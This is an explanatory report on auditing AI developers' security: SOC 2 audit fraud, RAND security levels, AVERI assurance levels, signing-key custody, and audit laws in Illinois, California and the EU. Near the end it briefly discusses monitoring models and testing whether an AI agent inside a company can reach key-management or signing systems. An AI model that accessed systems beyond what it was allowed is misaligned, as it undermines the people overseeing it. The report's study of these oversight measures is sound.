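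Until recently, a reviewer might also have opened only one SOC 2 file, and a copied report looks normal on its own. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 under which a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, may compare about five reports from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, she should probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards.

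She needs at least two copied reports in her sample to notice the copying. If a firm copies a fraction $q$ of its reports and she picks five at random, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-q)^5-5q(1-q)^4$$

This gives 81% if half the reports are copies, but only 26% if a fifth are. The new approach should therefore work well against a firm that copies most of its reports, which is what DeepDelver alleges. It is much less likely to expose a firm that does honest work for its large clients and copies the rest.

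The AICPA knew about part of the problem years earlier. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024) reports that a December 2022 reviewer alert discussed unique risks in SOC 2 work, including auditors relying too much on compliance tools. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) complains that people repeatedly reported bad audit firms and that none faced meaningful discipline. Probo, another compliance company, has a commercial interest in the matter, but its complaint is specific enough that the AICPA could answer it by publishing how many reports it received and what it did about them.

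Independence rules allow an auditor to work with a compliance platform like Delve and accept customers from it. However, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that the auditor's independence may suffer if she depends on the platform for many of her clients, or if it sets her deadlines or controls her fee. She also can't let the platform promise customers a clean result on her behalf.

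The prices DeepDelver reported suggest why these rules matter. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. When DeepDelver contacted a certifier that Delve used, a director there offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for under 20 hours of work across both. An honest auditor would struggle to test a full set of controls for that price. The figures come from an anonymous source and don't show who set the auditors' fees in Delve's packages.

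ISO 27001 relies on accreditation instead of licences, and an accreditor such as ANAB may also notice copied work when it reads a certifier's files. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditors, runs IAF CertSearch, a public database of certificates from accredited certifiers. A search can expose a forged or withdrawn certificate. A missing entry is a reason to ask questions but not proof of a problem, because the database may be incomplete. SOC 2 has no comparable public register of audit reports, so a customer has to ask the accounting firm whether a report is genuine.

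A registry entry shows that the certifier issued the certificate, not that it did the audit properly. DigiNotar's certificate was genuine too.

### Checking a SOC 2 report

A customer who has the full SOC 2 report can do much of this checking in an afternoon. The law firm article on Mondaq recommends asking about scope, dates, independence and implausible results. The steps below add checks of the public registers and for the warning signs in the Delve leak, and apply all of these checks to keys.

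1. Look up the accounting firm's licence. The name and licence number should match those in the report.
2. Find the firm's latest peer review and read the rating and any deficiencies. Enrolment alone is not enough.
3. Contact the firm, using details from the licence register, and ask whether it issued this report.
4. Check whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2 and when the audit period ended.
5. Find the KMS, the HSMs, the build system and the weight storage in the system description. Anything missing, or carved out to a cloud provider, needs separate evidence.
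6. Compare the criteria that management claims with the ones the auditor tested. DeepDelver found a report that claimed all five but contained tests only for security.
7. Read the tests for keys. "Inspected the policy" is weaker evidence than "compared the KMS administrators with the list of approved staff".
8. Count the controls that the auditor could not test because nothing happened, and ask the company whether that is true.
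9. Search the web for a few oddly worded sentences, or compare the report with another from the same auditor.
10. Ask the company for one piece of underlying evidence, such as the log entry for the last replacement of $K_m$.

The third and tenth steps are probably the most useful, because a well-written fake could pass most of the others. Few customers seem to take them. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never opened the report, although others asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it. The company lost several sales as a result.

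### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

The audited company nearly always chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else next year. A strict auditor may therefore lose business to a lenient one. But an accounting firm that signs false reports risks being sued and losing its licence and its reputation with other clients. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible firms for SOC 2. Theory alone can't show which pressure is stronger.

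The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. State rules required each plant to hire an auditor to measure its air and water pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly left 240 plants under this system and moved 233 to a new one with four changes:

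- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that they had not measured honestly. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

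Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference probably came from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest people.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can become very lenient when their clients choose and pay them, but it doesn't show how lenient SOC 2 auditors are. The regulator in Gujarat could punish a plant for a bad reading, so plants had a clear reason to want false ones. A customer who asks a start-up for a SOC 2 report can only take its business elsewhere, but losing a large sale may worry the start-up just as much. SOC 2 auditors also have more to lose than the auditors in Gujarat did, at least if state boards enforce their rules. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

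Key management is also harder to measure than smokestack emissions, which a second engineer can check by putting a probe in the same chimney and comparing the readings. A second security auditor can re-read a KMS policy or compare the HSM's accounts with the staff list, but can't repeat last year's key ceremony. Two competent reviewers of Meta's system also found different problems. Paying auditors for agreement with a second auditor might lead them to report only what is easy to confirm.

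Assigning auditors at random would also be awkward, because few can examine an HSM competently and an AI developer has good reasons to limit how many outsiders learn how it protects its weights. The developer could instead choose from a short list of qualified firms, with a central fund paying the fee. SOC 2 has no body to run such a fund, though there are proposals for an overseer of AI auditors.

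Repeat checks would transfer most easily. Suppose an overseer re-examines 5% of audits at random and always recognises a false one. An auditor who signs 20 false reports has a $1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of getting caught. One who signs a single false report to please an important client has a 5% chance, so deterring him takes a large penalty. If the report earns him $10,000 in future fees, he loses money on average only if the penalty exceeds $200,000.

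## Proposed audit standards from RAND, the Cloud Security Alliance and AVERI

An overseer who re-examines audits needs to know what an audit should have covered. RAND, a research organisation, has turned one of its five security levels into a list of controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written instructions for auditors of companies that train models. AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, has proposed a scale for how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

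### RAND's levels and the attackers behind them

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts to define its five security levels, and 14 of them worked for leading AI companies. It thanks Jason Clinton, who defended Anthropic's security in the dispute with Habryka, for his contribution. The companies therefore helped shape a scale that others now use to judge them, though a realistic scale would have been hard to write without them.

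The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 attacks on RAND's list against an average technology company. For example, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable states more than 80%. RAND then put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it is meant to stop. Eight attacks scored 1 for everyone except the leading state groups, so defences against them first appear at Level 4 or 5.

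| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures that affect keys or decryption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypt the weights with keys of at least 128 bits, as a best effort |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Keep all keys in a key-management system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Require several people to authorise sensitive access, and let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
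| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state groups | Use trusted execution environments where available, and limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | Allow no alternative way to recover a key |

The scores refer to a single attempt. An attacker with a 10% chance of success who makes ten independent attempts has a $1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. RAND thinks the groups at Level 4 can each run more than 100 such operations a year, though presumably against many different targets.

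Under the Level 5 rule on keys, a developer that loses the key to its only copy of a model has to train the model again. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. With a 0.1% chance of such a loss each year, the expected cost for a $200 million model is $200,000 a year. A developer might accept that cost because a thief can also use any emergency route to the key.

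RAND also wants two independent layers of security at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer. If the layers really are independent, he has a 1% chance of getting through two and a 0.01% chance of getting through four. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that one weakness defeats every layer, perhaps because the same administrator manages them all. With $n$ layers, his chance is then

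$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^n$$

This is about 2% for two layers and about 1% for four or eight, so an auditor will learn more by finding out who can administer each layer than by counting them.

The experts disagreed most about measures that would make work slower. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. As a partial answer, RAND proposes giving more people access through restricted software that lets them use a model without copying it. The same approach suits a signing key, since an engineer can request a signature without having access to the key.

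RAND's 2024 report is about theft. It explicitly excludes model integrity, and its overview of the five levels does not include signing weights.

In 2024, RAND considered Level 5 impossible to reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can now build Level 5 facilities with proven technologies, as long as the facilities only run trained models. The design relies partly on data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. If weights enter through a diode, nobody can copy them out through the same connection. But a diode would also let altered weights in, so the facility would still need to check the weights' signature as they enter.

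### A list of controls for Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out one security level in a form much closer to an audit standard. It contains 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue behind FedRAMP, and addresses 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible. Assessors who know the catalogue can use the same methods as in a FedRAMP assessment.

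RAND designed the controls so that a developer can introduce them over six to twelve months. That works out at five to ten controls a week, which would be very fast for a company starting from nothing. A company with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits should already have many of the ordinary controls, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave. The controls that change how researchers access the weights will probably take most of the time.

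The number of controls reveals little about how well the framework protects keys, because NIST's catalogue leaves many details for others to fill in. An auditor who wants to use RAND's framework for key custody and signing should start with its treatment of five NIST controls:

| NIST control | What the auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| SC-12, key management | Specific rules on where keys are kept and how often the developer replaces them |
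| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people's approval for using a key and for editing the KMS policy |
| CM-14, signed components | Whether model weights count as components that need a signature |
| SI-7, integrity | A check of the weights each time a server loads them |
| CA-2(1), independent assessors | Whether the assessor must come from outside the company, since NIST also accepts impartial staff |

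Dual authorisation, which no FedRAMP baseline includes, is the most important of these at Level 3, because the level covers insiders.

### Are Anthropic and OpenAI at Level 3?

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

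This is weak evidence, because neither account identifies the reviewers or describes what they tested. They could have reached the "at Level 3" finding by spending months trying to steal the weights, or just by comparing the companies' policies with RAND's tables.

However, Anthropic's statements fit the story fairly well. RAND's Level 3 covers insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated ones. Despite the similar names, a company could meet every ASL-3 requirement and still fall short of Level 3. Gupta also reports that Anthropic does not think any leading developer is yet secure enough against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers.

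### The Cloud Security Alliance's instructions for auditors

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls for AI. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released in June 2026, lists what an auditor should check for each control at a company that trains and distributes models.

One instruction requires the auditor to verify that files such as weights and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, "are signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment". This is more explicit than SOC 2, ISO 42001 or FedRAMP, which a developer can pass without signing any weights. But the instruction does not specify who may use the signing key or what "validated" means. A strict auditor would try to load an unsigned model, while a lenient one might accept a document showing that somebody had tested the model's performance.

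For keys and other secrets used in deployment, the auditor must verify that the developer uses a key-management system and review "access logs or secret rotation policies". An auditor could meet the second requirement by reading only the policy, and would then not notice if the developer had stopped replacing its keys, as Microsoft did.

The matrix also has one domain for cryptography and key management and another for model security. An auditor should use both alongside the deployment instructions, which cover only part of a key's lifecycle.

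The guidelines cover completeness particularly well. Before choosing a sample, the auditor must get an inventory of the models that the developer built or changed during the period and compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. If the inventory lists 40 models but the training logs show 43, the missing three may be failed experiments or working models whose weights nobody signed or encrypted.

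Another control requires the developer to have an independent assessment at least once a year. The auditor obtains any SOC 2 and ISO audit reports and confirms that their scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. A FedRAMP assessment would usually leave out the training cluster, so this requirement would close a gap. It also means that one auditor may rely on another's work, and if the SOC 2 report is false, a second auditor who reads only its scope section will repeat the mistake.

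Anthropic's earlier CSA STAR Level 2 assessment used the Alliance's controls for cloud services, so it does not show that the company meets the AI matrix. A customer who sees "CSA STAR" on a developer's website should ask which controls the assessor used.

### AVERI's four assurance levels

RAND's levels describe how secure a system is. Auditors also need to express how sure they are of the level, because they might be certain that a system is at Level 2 or only suspect that it is at Level 4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

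At the lower levels, the auditor relies mostly on information from the company and can reach conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, she relies less on the company's word and examines more of the company. AAL-1 matches the best current practice in AI, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change her conclusion.

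Almost 50 people contributed to the paper, though not all of them endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI models or test products, such as METR and UL Solutions, which could gain business if audits became common. Their experience is still useful because they know what access developers currently refuse.

### One claim about the signing key

Suppose a developer claims that no single employee can use its weight-signing key. To test this, the auditor first has to find every route to a signature. For each route $r$, let $m_r$ be the smallest number of employees who could complete it together. The weakest route determines whether the claim is true:

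$$m = \min_r m_r$$

The claim is that $m \geq 2$. At an imaginary developer, the routes might look like this:

| Route to a signature | Employees needed |
|---|---|
| Submit a model and have a colleague approve it | 2 |
| Restore the key to a backup HSM with three smartcards | 3 |
| Change the approval software, which requires a code review | 2 |
| Log in to the emergency account | 1 |

Here $m = 1$, so the claim is false, even though the first three routes would pass any test. An auditor could examine thousands of approvals from the normal route without discovering this.

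Brundage and colleagues describe the levels in general terms. Applied to this claim, they might require the following evidence:

| Level | Evidence the auditor would need | What she would still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The signing procedure, the HSM's settings, a list of people with access, and a demonstration in which the system refuses a single employee | The documents are accurate and describe every route |
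| AAL-2 | Direct access to the live settings, signing code and full log; interviews with staff she chooses; her own tests of backup, emergency and administrator access | The developer has not hidden another copy of the key or altered the log |
| AAL-3 | Evidence from outside the developer's control, such as a ceremony she attended, a signed statement from the HSM that the key can't leave it, and a copy of the log that the developer can't edit | The developer has not staged the evidence, for instance with a second HSM |
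| AAL-4 | Proof that no other usable copy of the key exists, and that the two approvers are different people acting independently | Very little |

The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would probably reveal the most mistakes, because developers who don't mention an emergency account are more likely to have forgotten it, or to consider it part of a different system, than to be deceiving the auditor. Trail of Bits had this kind of access when it reviewed Meta's private inference system, although it examined one product rather than the whole company.

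AAL-3 needs better technical tools. Some HSMs can already produce a signed statement that they created a key internally and will not export it. Such a statement rules out a class of hidden copies, but it doesn't show how many people can ask the HSM to sign. To establish that, the auditor also needs remote attestation from the server that collects the approvals and a review of that server's code.

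AAL-4 is far harder because the auditor has to prove that no other copy of the key exists. A deceptive developer could create the key on an ordinary computer, copy it, and import it into the HSM during a convincing ceremony. The auditor could prevent this by bringing an HSM she trusts and having it create a new key in front of her. But she would also have to know that nobody tampered with the HSM after she left, and that no single employee controls both accounts that approve signatures.

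The developer could avoid some of this problem by requiring a second signature from an outside body. A user would accept a model only if both

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_1, H(W), s_1) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(pk_2, H(W), s_2)$$

succeeded, where the developer holds the first private key and the outside body holds the second. An employee who secretly controlled the developer's key could then still sign a model, but users would reject it. The outside body would become part of the release process, however, so somebody else would have to audit it.

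Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits of a company's general safety and security not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research, and the leading developers to run early trials. Signing keys are a good subject for an early trial because a claim about one key is much narrower than a claim about a whole company. A developer could probably provide most of the AAL-3 evidence for such a claim today if it planned the key ceremony with the auditor in advance.

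### When a conclusion expires

A finding that $m \geq 2$ can become false within hours if an administrator adds an emergency account or gives a colleague a second smartcard. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically if one no longer holds.

For the signing key, the auditor could record the HSM's firmware version, a hash of the approval software and the list of authorised people. A program could compare these with the live system every hour and mark the finding as out of date after any unexplained change. Auditors would still need periodic interviews to assess things that change more slowly, such as whether staff feel able to refuse a manager who wants a quick approval.

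### Accrediting and overseeing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An endorsement for key management would be valuable, because an auditor skilled at testing models for dangerous behaviour may never have worked with a hardware security module.

They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit that could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They suggest that, until such a body exists, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results.

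A body like this could have helped in the disputes over DigiNotar and Delve by inspecting the auditors' working papers. It would need the right to see them without the client's permission, because a client with a false audit report has no reason to agree.

The paper's independence rules include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and the experiment in Gujarat supports this.

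### Objections and replies

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow down AI development. Some measures take little time. If a developer signs 40 models a year and two people each spend 15 minutes on every model, the two-person rule takes 20 hours of work a year. For more demanding measures, RAND suggests that developers finish one security level before starting the next, unless they need several levels within a few years. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

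The objection that security controls are too burdensome is strongest against Level 5, where staff would have to deal with isolated networks every day. It is weak against signing controls, because few people use them and they do not interrupt research.

**Disclosure.** An audit report that lists every route to the signing key would be very useful to a thief, and each auditor who knows the routes is a possible target. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends common tiers of access and shared security rules, including giving outsiders no more data than they need.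 It also warns against letting security concerns block important safety evaluations.

This is a good reply for keys. An auditor never needs to see the private key, and a developer can publish the claim, the assurance level and the date without revealing any of the routes. Readers of the summary would still have to trust the auditor, so solving the disclosure problem also requires overseeing auditors.

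Under a framework with 262 controls, a developer that implements all but one can report that it is 99.6% complete, even if the missing control is dual authorisation for the signing key. RAND pointed out in 2024 that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. It also warned that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. But if a framework is too flexible, a company can follow every instruction and still be insecure.

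Lists of controls also go out of date. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If someone could calculate a developer's private key from its public key, guarding the private key perfectly would no longer help. Anyone writing a list of controls in August would probably not have had that in mind. Thiergart and colleagues argue that security standards for AI data centres need to be easy to update.

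Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. An auditor examining the signing key could then investigate the emergency account beyond the original scope, but this flexibility also makes audits harder to compare. A sensible compromise would be to combine a fixed list of basic controls with one open-ended task, such as trying to obtain a signature single-handedly. RAND studied how regulators in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards, and identified leadership as one of the foundations of a successful system.

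**Too few auditors.** Auditing a signing key at AAL-2 requires auditors who understand HSMs, cloud permissions and how AI developers move their models. Trail of Bits and NCC Group together spent about 180 person-days on one WhatsApp system. If each of ten leading developers needed 400 person-days a year for an audit of its keys and weights, the total would be 4,000 person-days, or about 18 people working full time. The industry could find 18 people, but a complete audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues want would also cover misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms, and would need many more.

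The proposed independence rules make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. The people who best understand how an AI developer protects its weights have usually worked for one, and a waiting period would keep them out of audits while their knowledge is most current. The paper suggests that audit firms form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill gaps in their expertise. For key management, they could recruit from banks and certificate authorities, whose staff have run HSMs and key ceremonies for decades and have no ties to AI companies.

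## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

Developers can ignore the proposals from RAND, the Cloud Security Alliance and AVERI, but the law will soon require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had AI safety laws, but that neither requires audits.

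California passed SB 53 in 2025. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside security reviews. In autumn 2026, six companies signed a White House accord in which they promised external audits, and three US agencies recommended such audits in guidance on incidents during training and testing.

| Text | Who gets audited | By whom | Against what | What the public sees | Keys, signing and weight access |
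|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than $10^{26}$ operations and revenue above $500 million | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The law, including the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | By implication, for unreleased weights |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | Not applicable | The developer's own framework and reports | By implication, for unreleased weights |
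| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Independent external security reviewers | The effectiveness of security measures | Usually nothing; reviews go to the EU's AI Office | Encryption keys and weight access by name |
| White House accord | The six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator | The company's own controls | Nothing specified | Not by name |
| US agencies' incident practices | Anyone who volunteers | External auditors and evaluators | Control, monitoring and detection procedures | Nothing specified | Copying weights and revoking credentials by name |

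### What the Illinois auditor examines

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements.

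The Act does not mention encryption keys, HSMs or signatures. But a developer can hardly prevent unauthorised transfer of its weights without controlling who can decrypt them, and it needs a signature or a similar check to detect modification. An auditor checking compliance carefully would therefore ask about both decryption and signing keys.

The word "unreleased" limits the audit. The clause would not cover the key that IBM uses to sign Granite for the public, or a certificate for signing Mac applications. The Act does not define the word, and a developer might argue that it has "released" a closed model once customers can use it. If that argument succeeded, the audit would exclude the weights that a thief most wants. The more natural reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, and the state could confirm this in guidance.

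The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. A firm that tests models for dangerous behaviour could qualify even if it had never examined an HSM. The Act does not require a licence or accreditation, set an assurance level like AVERI's, or create a body to oversee auditors. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no agreed standards yet.

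The developer chooses and pays the auditor but is not allowed to make the payment depend on the result. This rule removes the auditor's most obvious incentive to lie, but not the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove.

Developers must give the auditor all the material she reasonably needs, but they can make her read it on their premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. These restrictions make sense for documents that show every route to a signing key. They would also make her work harder to check later, because without notes she would have little evidence to show an investigator.

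### What Illinois will publish

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit, explain their methods and conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and, as far as confidentiality allows, describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. Outsiders will learn much more from these disclosures than from an ISO certificate.

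The state may not learn much more than the public. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency get the redacted copy and can request the report "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to have some. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, was clearer and would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted report, according to *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo that compares audit rules.

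The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow one's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. An audit of keys and weights would also cost $1 million, at $2,500 a day for the 400 person-days assumed in the previous section, so a cynical developer might save nothing by complying in the first year. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

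Losing a key is not in itself a reportable incident under the Act. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy secretly copied a complete model, the developer would not have to report it unless some other harm on the Act's list followed. The annual audit is therefore one of the few times a developer might have to tell the state about a serious weakness in its weight security before anyone is hurt.

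### Audits in California's laws and bills

Illinois modelled its law substantially on California's and New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has an almost identical clause on securing unreleased weights. The state's Attorney General can penalise a large developer for breaking the promises in its framework, but it is hard to see how he would find out about a broken promise on keys unless an employee spoke up or something went wrong.

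A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement on 2 September 2025, as *AI Audits* recounts. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. The New York draft had included a review of internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor, both of which are now in the Illinois law.

Two other California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers that volunteered. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This version would have required each organisation to write its own audit plan covering model theft, among other risks, but it did not mention keys by name.

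This arrangement would give developers a strong reason to seek an audit without requiring one. It would also give them a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, since the legal defence would be the same whichever one they used. The Attorney General could withdraw a bad certifier's designation, but would first have to discover the problem, which is difficult when the evidence is confidential.

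AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. As drafted in 2025, it required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits and let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Customers could use the register to check whether an auditor exists and has attracted complaints, but not whether it understands key management.

Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. California's two-year legislative session closed on 31 August 2026, and a bill that had not passed by then has to be reintroduced.

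### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, who can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years for models already on the market. *AI Audits* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had signed the code by September 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers weights.

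That chapter is more specific about keys than any of the American texts. It has signatories keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, and encrypt those weights with at least 256-bit security. They should keep the encryption keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that protects keys on a single machine. It also calls for trusted execution environments with remote attestation where appropriate. A signatory can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

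The measures for unreleased weights focus on secrecy. They do not include signing the weights or replacing keys on a schedule.

The Code calls for regular security reviews by independent outsiders, along with attempts to break in and rewards for people who report flaws. In its Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these providers, a signatory includes any such reviews or explains why it has none. *AI Audits* stresses that none of this legally requires an audit. The AI Act does require outside audits, but only for some systems with "high-risk" uses.

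The Code sets a clear minimum for protecting weights but gives developers ways to avoid the outside check. Illinois requires an outside check, though developers write most of the standard themselves.

### A signing key that nobody replaces

Suppose a developer signs every version of its secret weights, and its servers load only signed versions. Its internal policy requires a new signing key each year, but it has never replaced the key it created in 2024. By the first Illinois audit in 2028, it has missed four replacements. Would the auditor have to report this?

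The answer depends largely on what the developer wrote in its published framework:

| Published framework | Does the Illinois auditor have to report the old key? |
|---|---|
| "We replace the key that signs unreleased weights every year" | Yes, if the lapse is material |
| "We protect signing keys under our internal key policy" | Arguably, if the internal policy counts as part of the framework |
| "We follow NIST's recommendations on key management" | Arguably, since NIST suggests replacing private signing keys every one to three years |
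| "We use appropriate cybersecurity practices" | Probably not |

In the first case, the developer has promised something and not done it. The Act requires the auditor to describe material deviations, the reasons for them and how the company could improve. It does not define "material", so she has to judge how much the lapse matters. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone copies the key unnoticed, the chance that a thief holds the current key after four years is

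$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 8\%$$

compared with about 2% after one year. This assumes that a thief who took an old key couldn't simply take the new one as well. An auditor might excuse a replacement that was two months late if the key was in an HSM with a clean log. It would be hard to excuse four missed replacements of the key that decides which weights the company's servers will run.

The second case is harder to decide. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and an internal key policy may well fit that definition. The developer would reply that it must publish its framework, so an unpublished policy can't be part of the framework. The auditor is entitled to read the policy either way. Even if she accepted the developer's argument, she could mention the old key in her assessment of internal controls, but the Act does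 not specify how much detail that assessment needs.

In the last case, the developer has hardly promised anything. HB 3506 would have covered this by requiring auditors to identify where a developer's protocol was too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied. SB 315 has no such requirement.

If the auditor reports the old key, the developer can redact the passage to protect its cybersecurity, but it must describe the redaction. It could also replace the key during the 30 days before publication, so the published finding would embarrass it but be of little use to a thief. Or it could remove the promise from its framework before the next audit, though it must publish any material change on its website with a justification.

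The EU Code does not require any outsider to report an old signing key. It sets no replacement schedule, and an outside reviewer might examine the network or the encryption keys instead. If the reviewer did report the signing key, the report would go to the AI Office as part of the Model Report. The Code also has signatories assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework. An honest developer that had promised annual replacement but missed it would record the lapse in that assessment, but no outsider has to confirm the assessment.

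### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence.) Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

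The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check this too, and give the results to a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They do not mention weights or keys. One promise is that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". To check this, an auditor could reasonably test whether an AI agent inside the company can reach the KMS or the signing service, but would have no particular reason to test whether a human administrator can.

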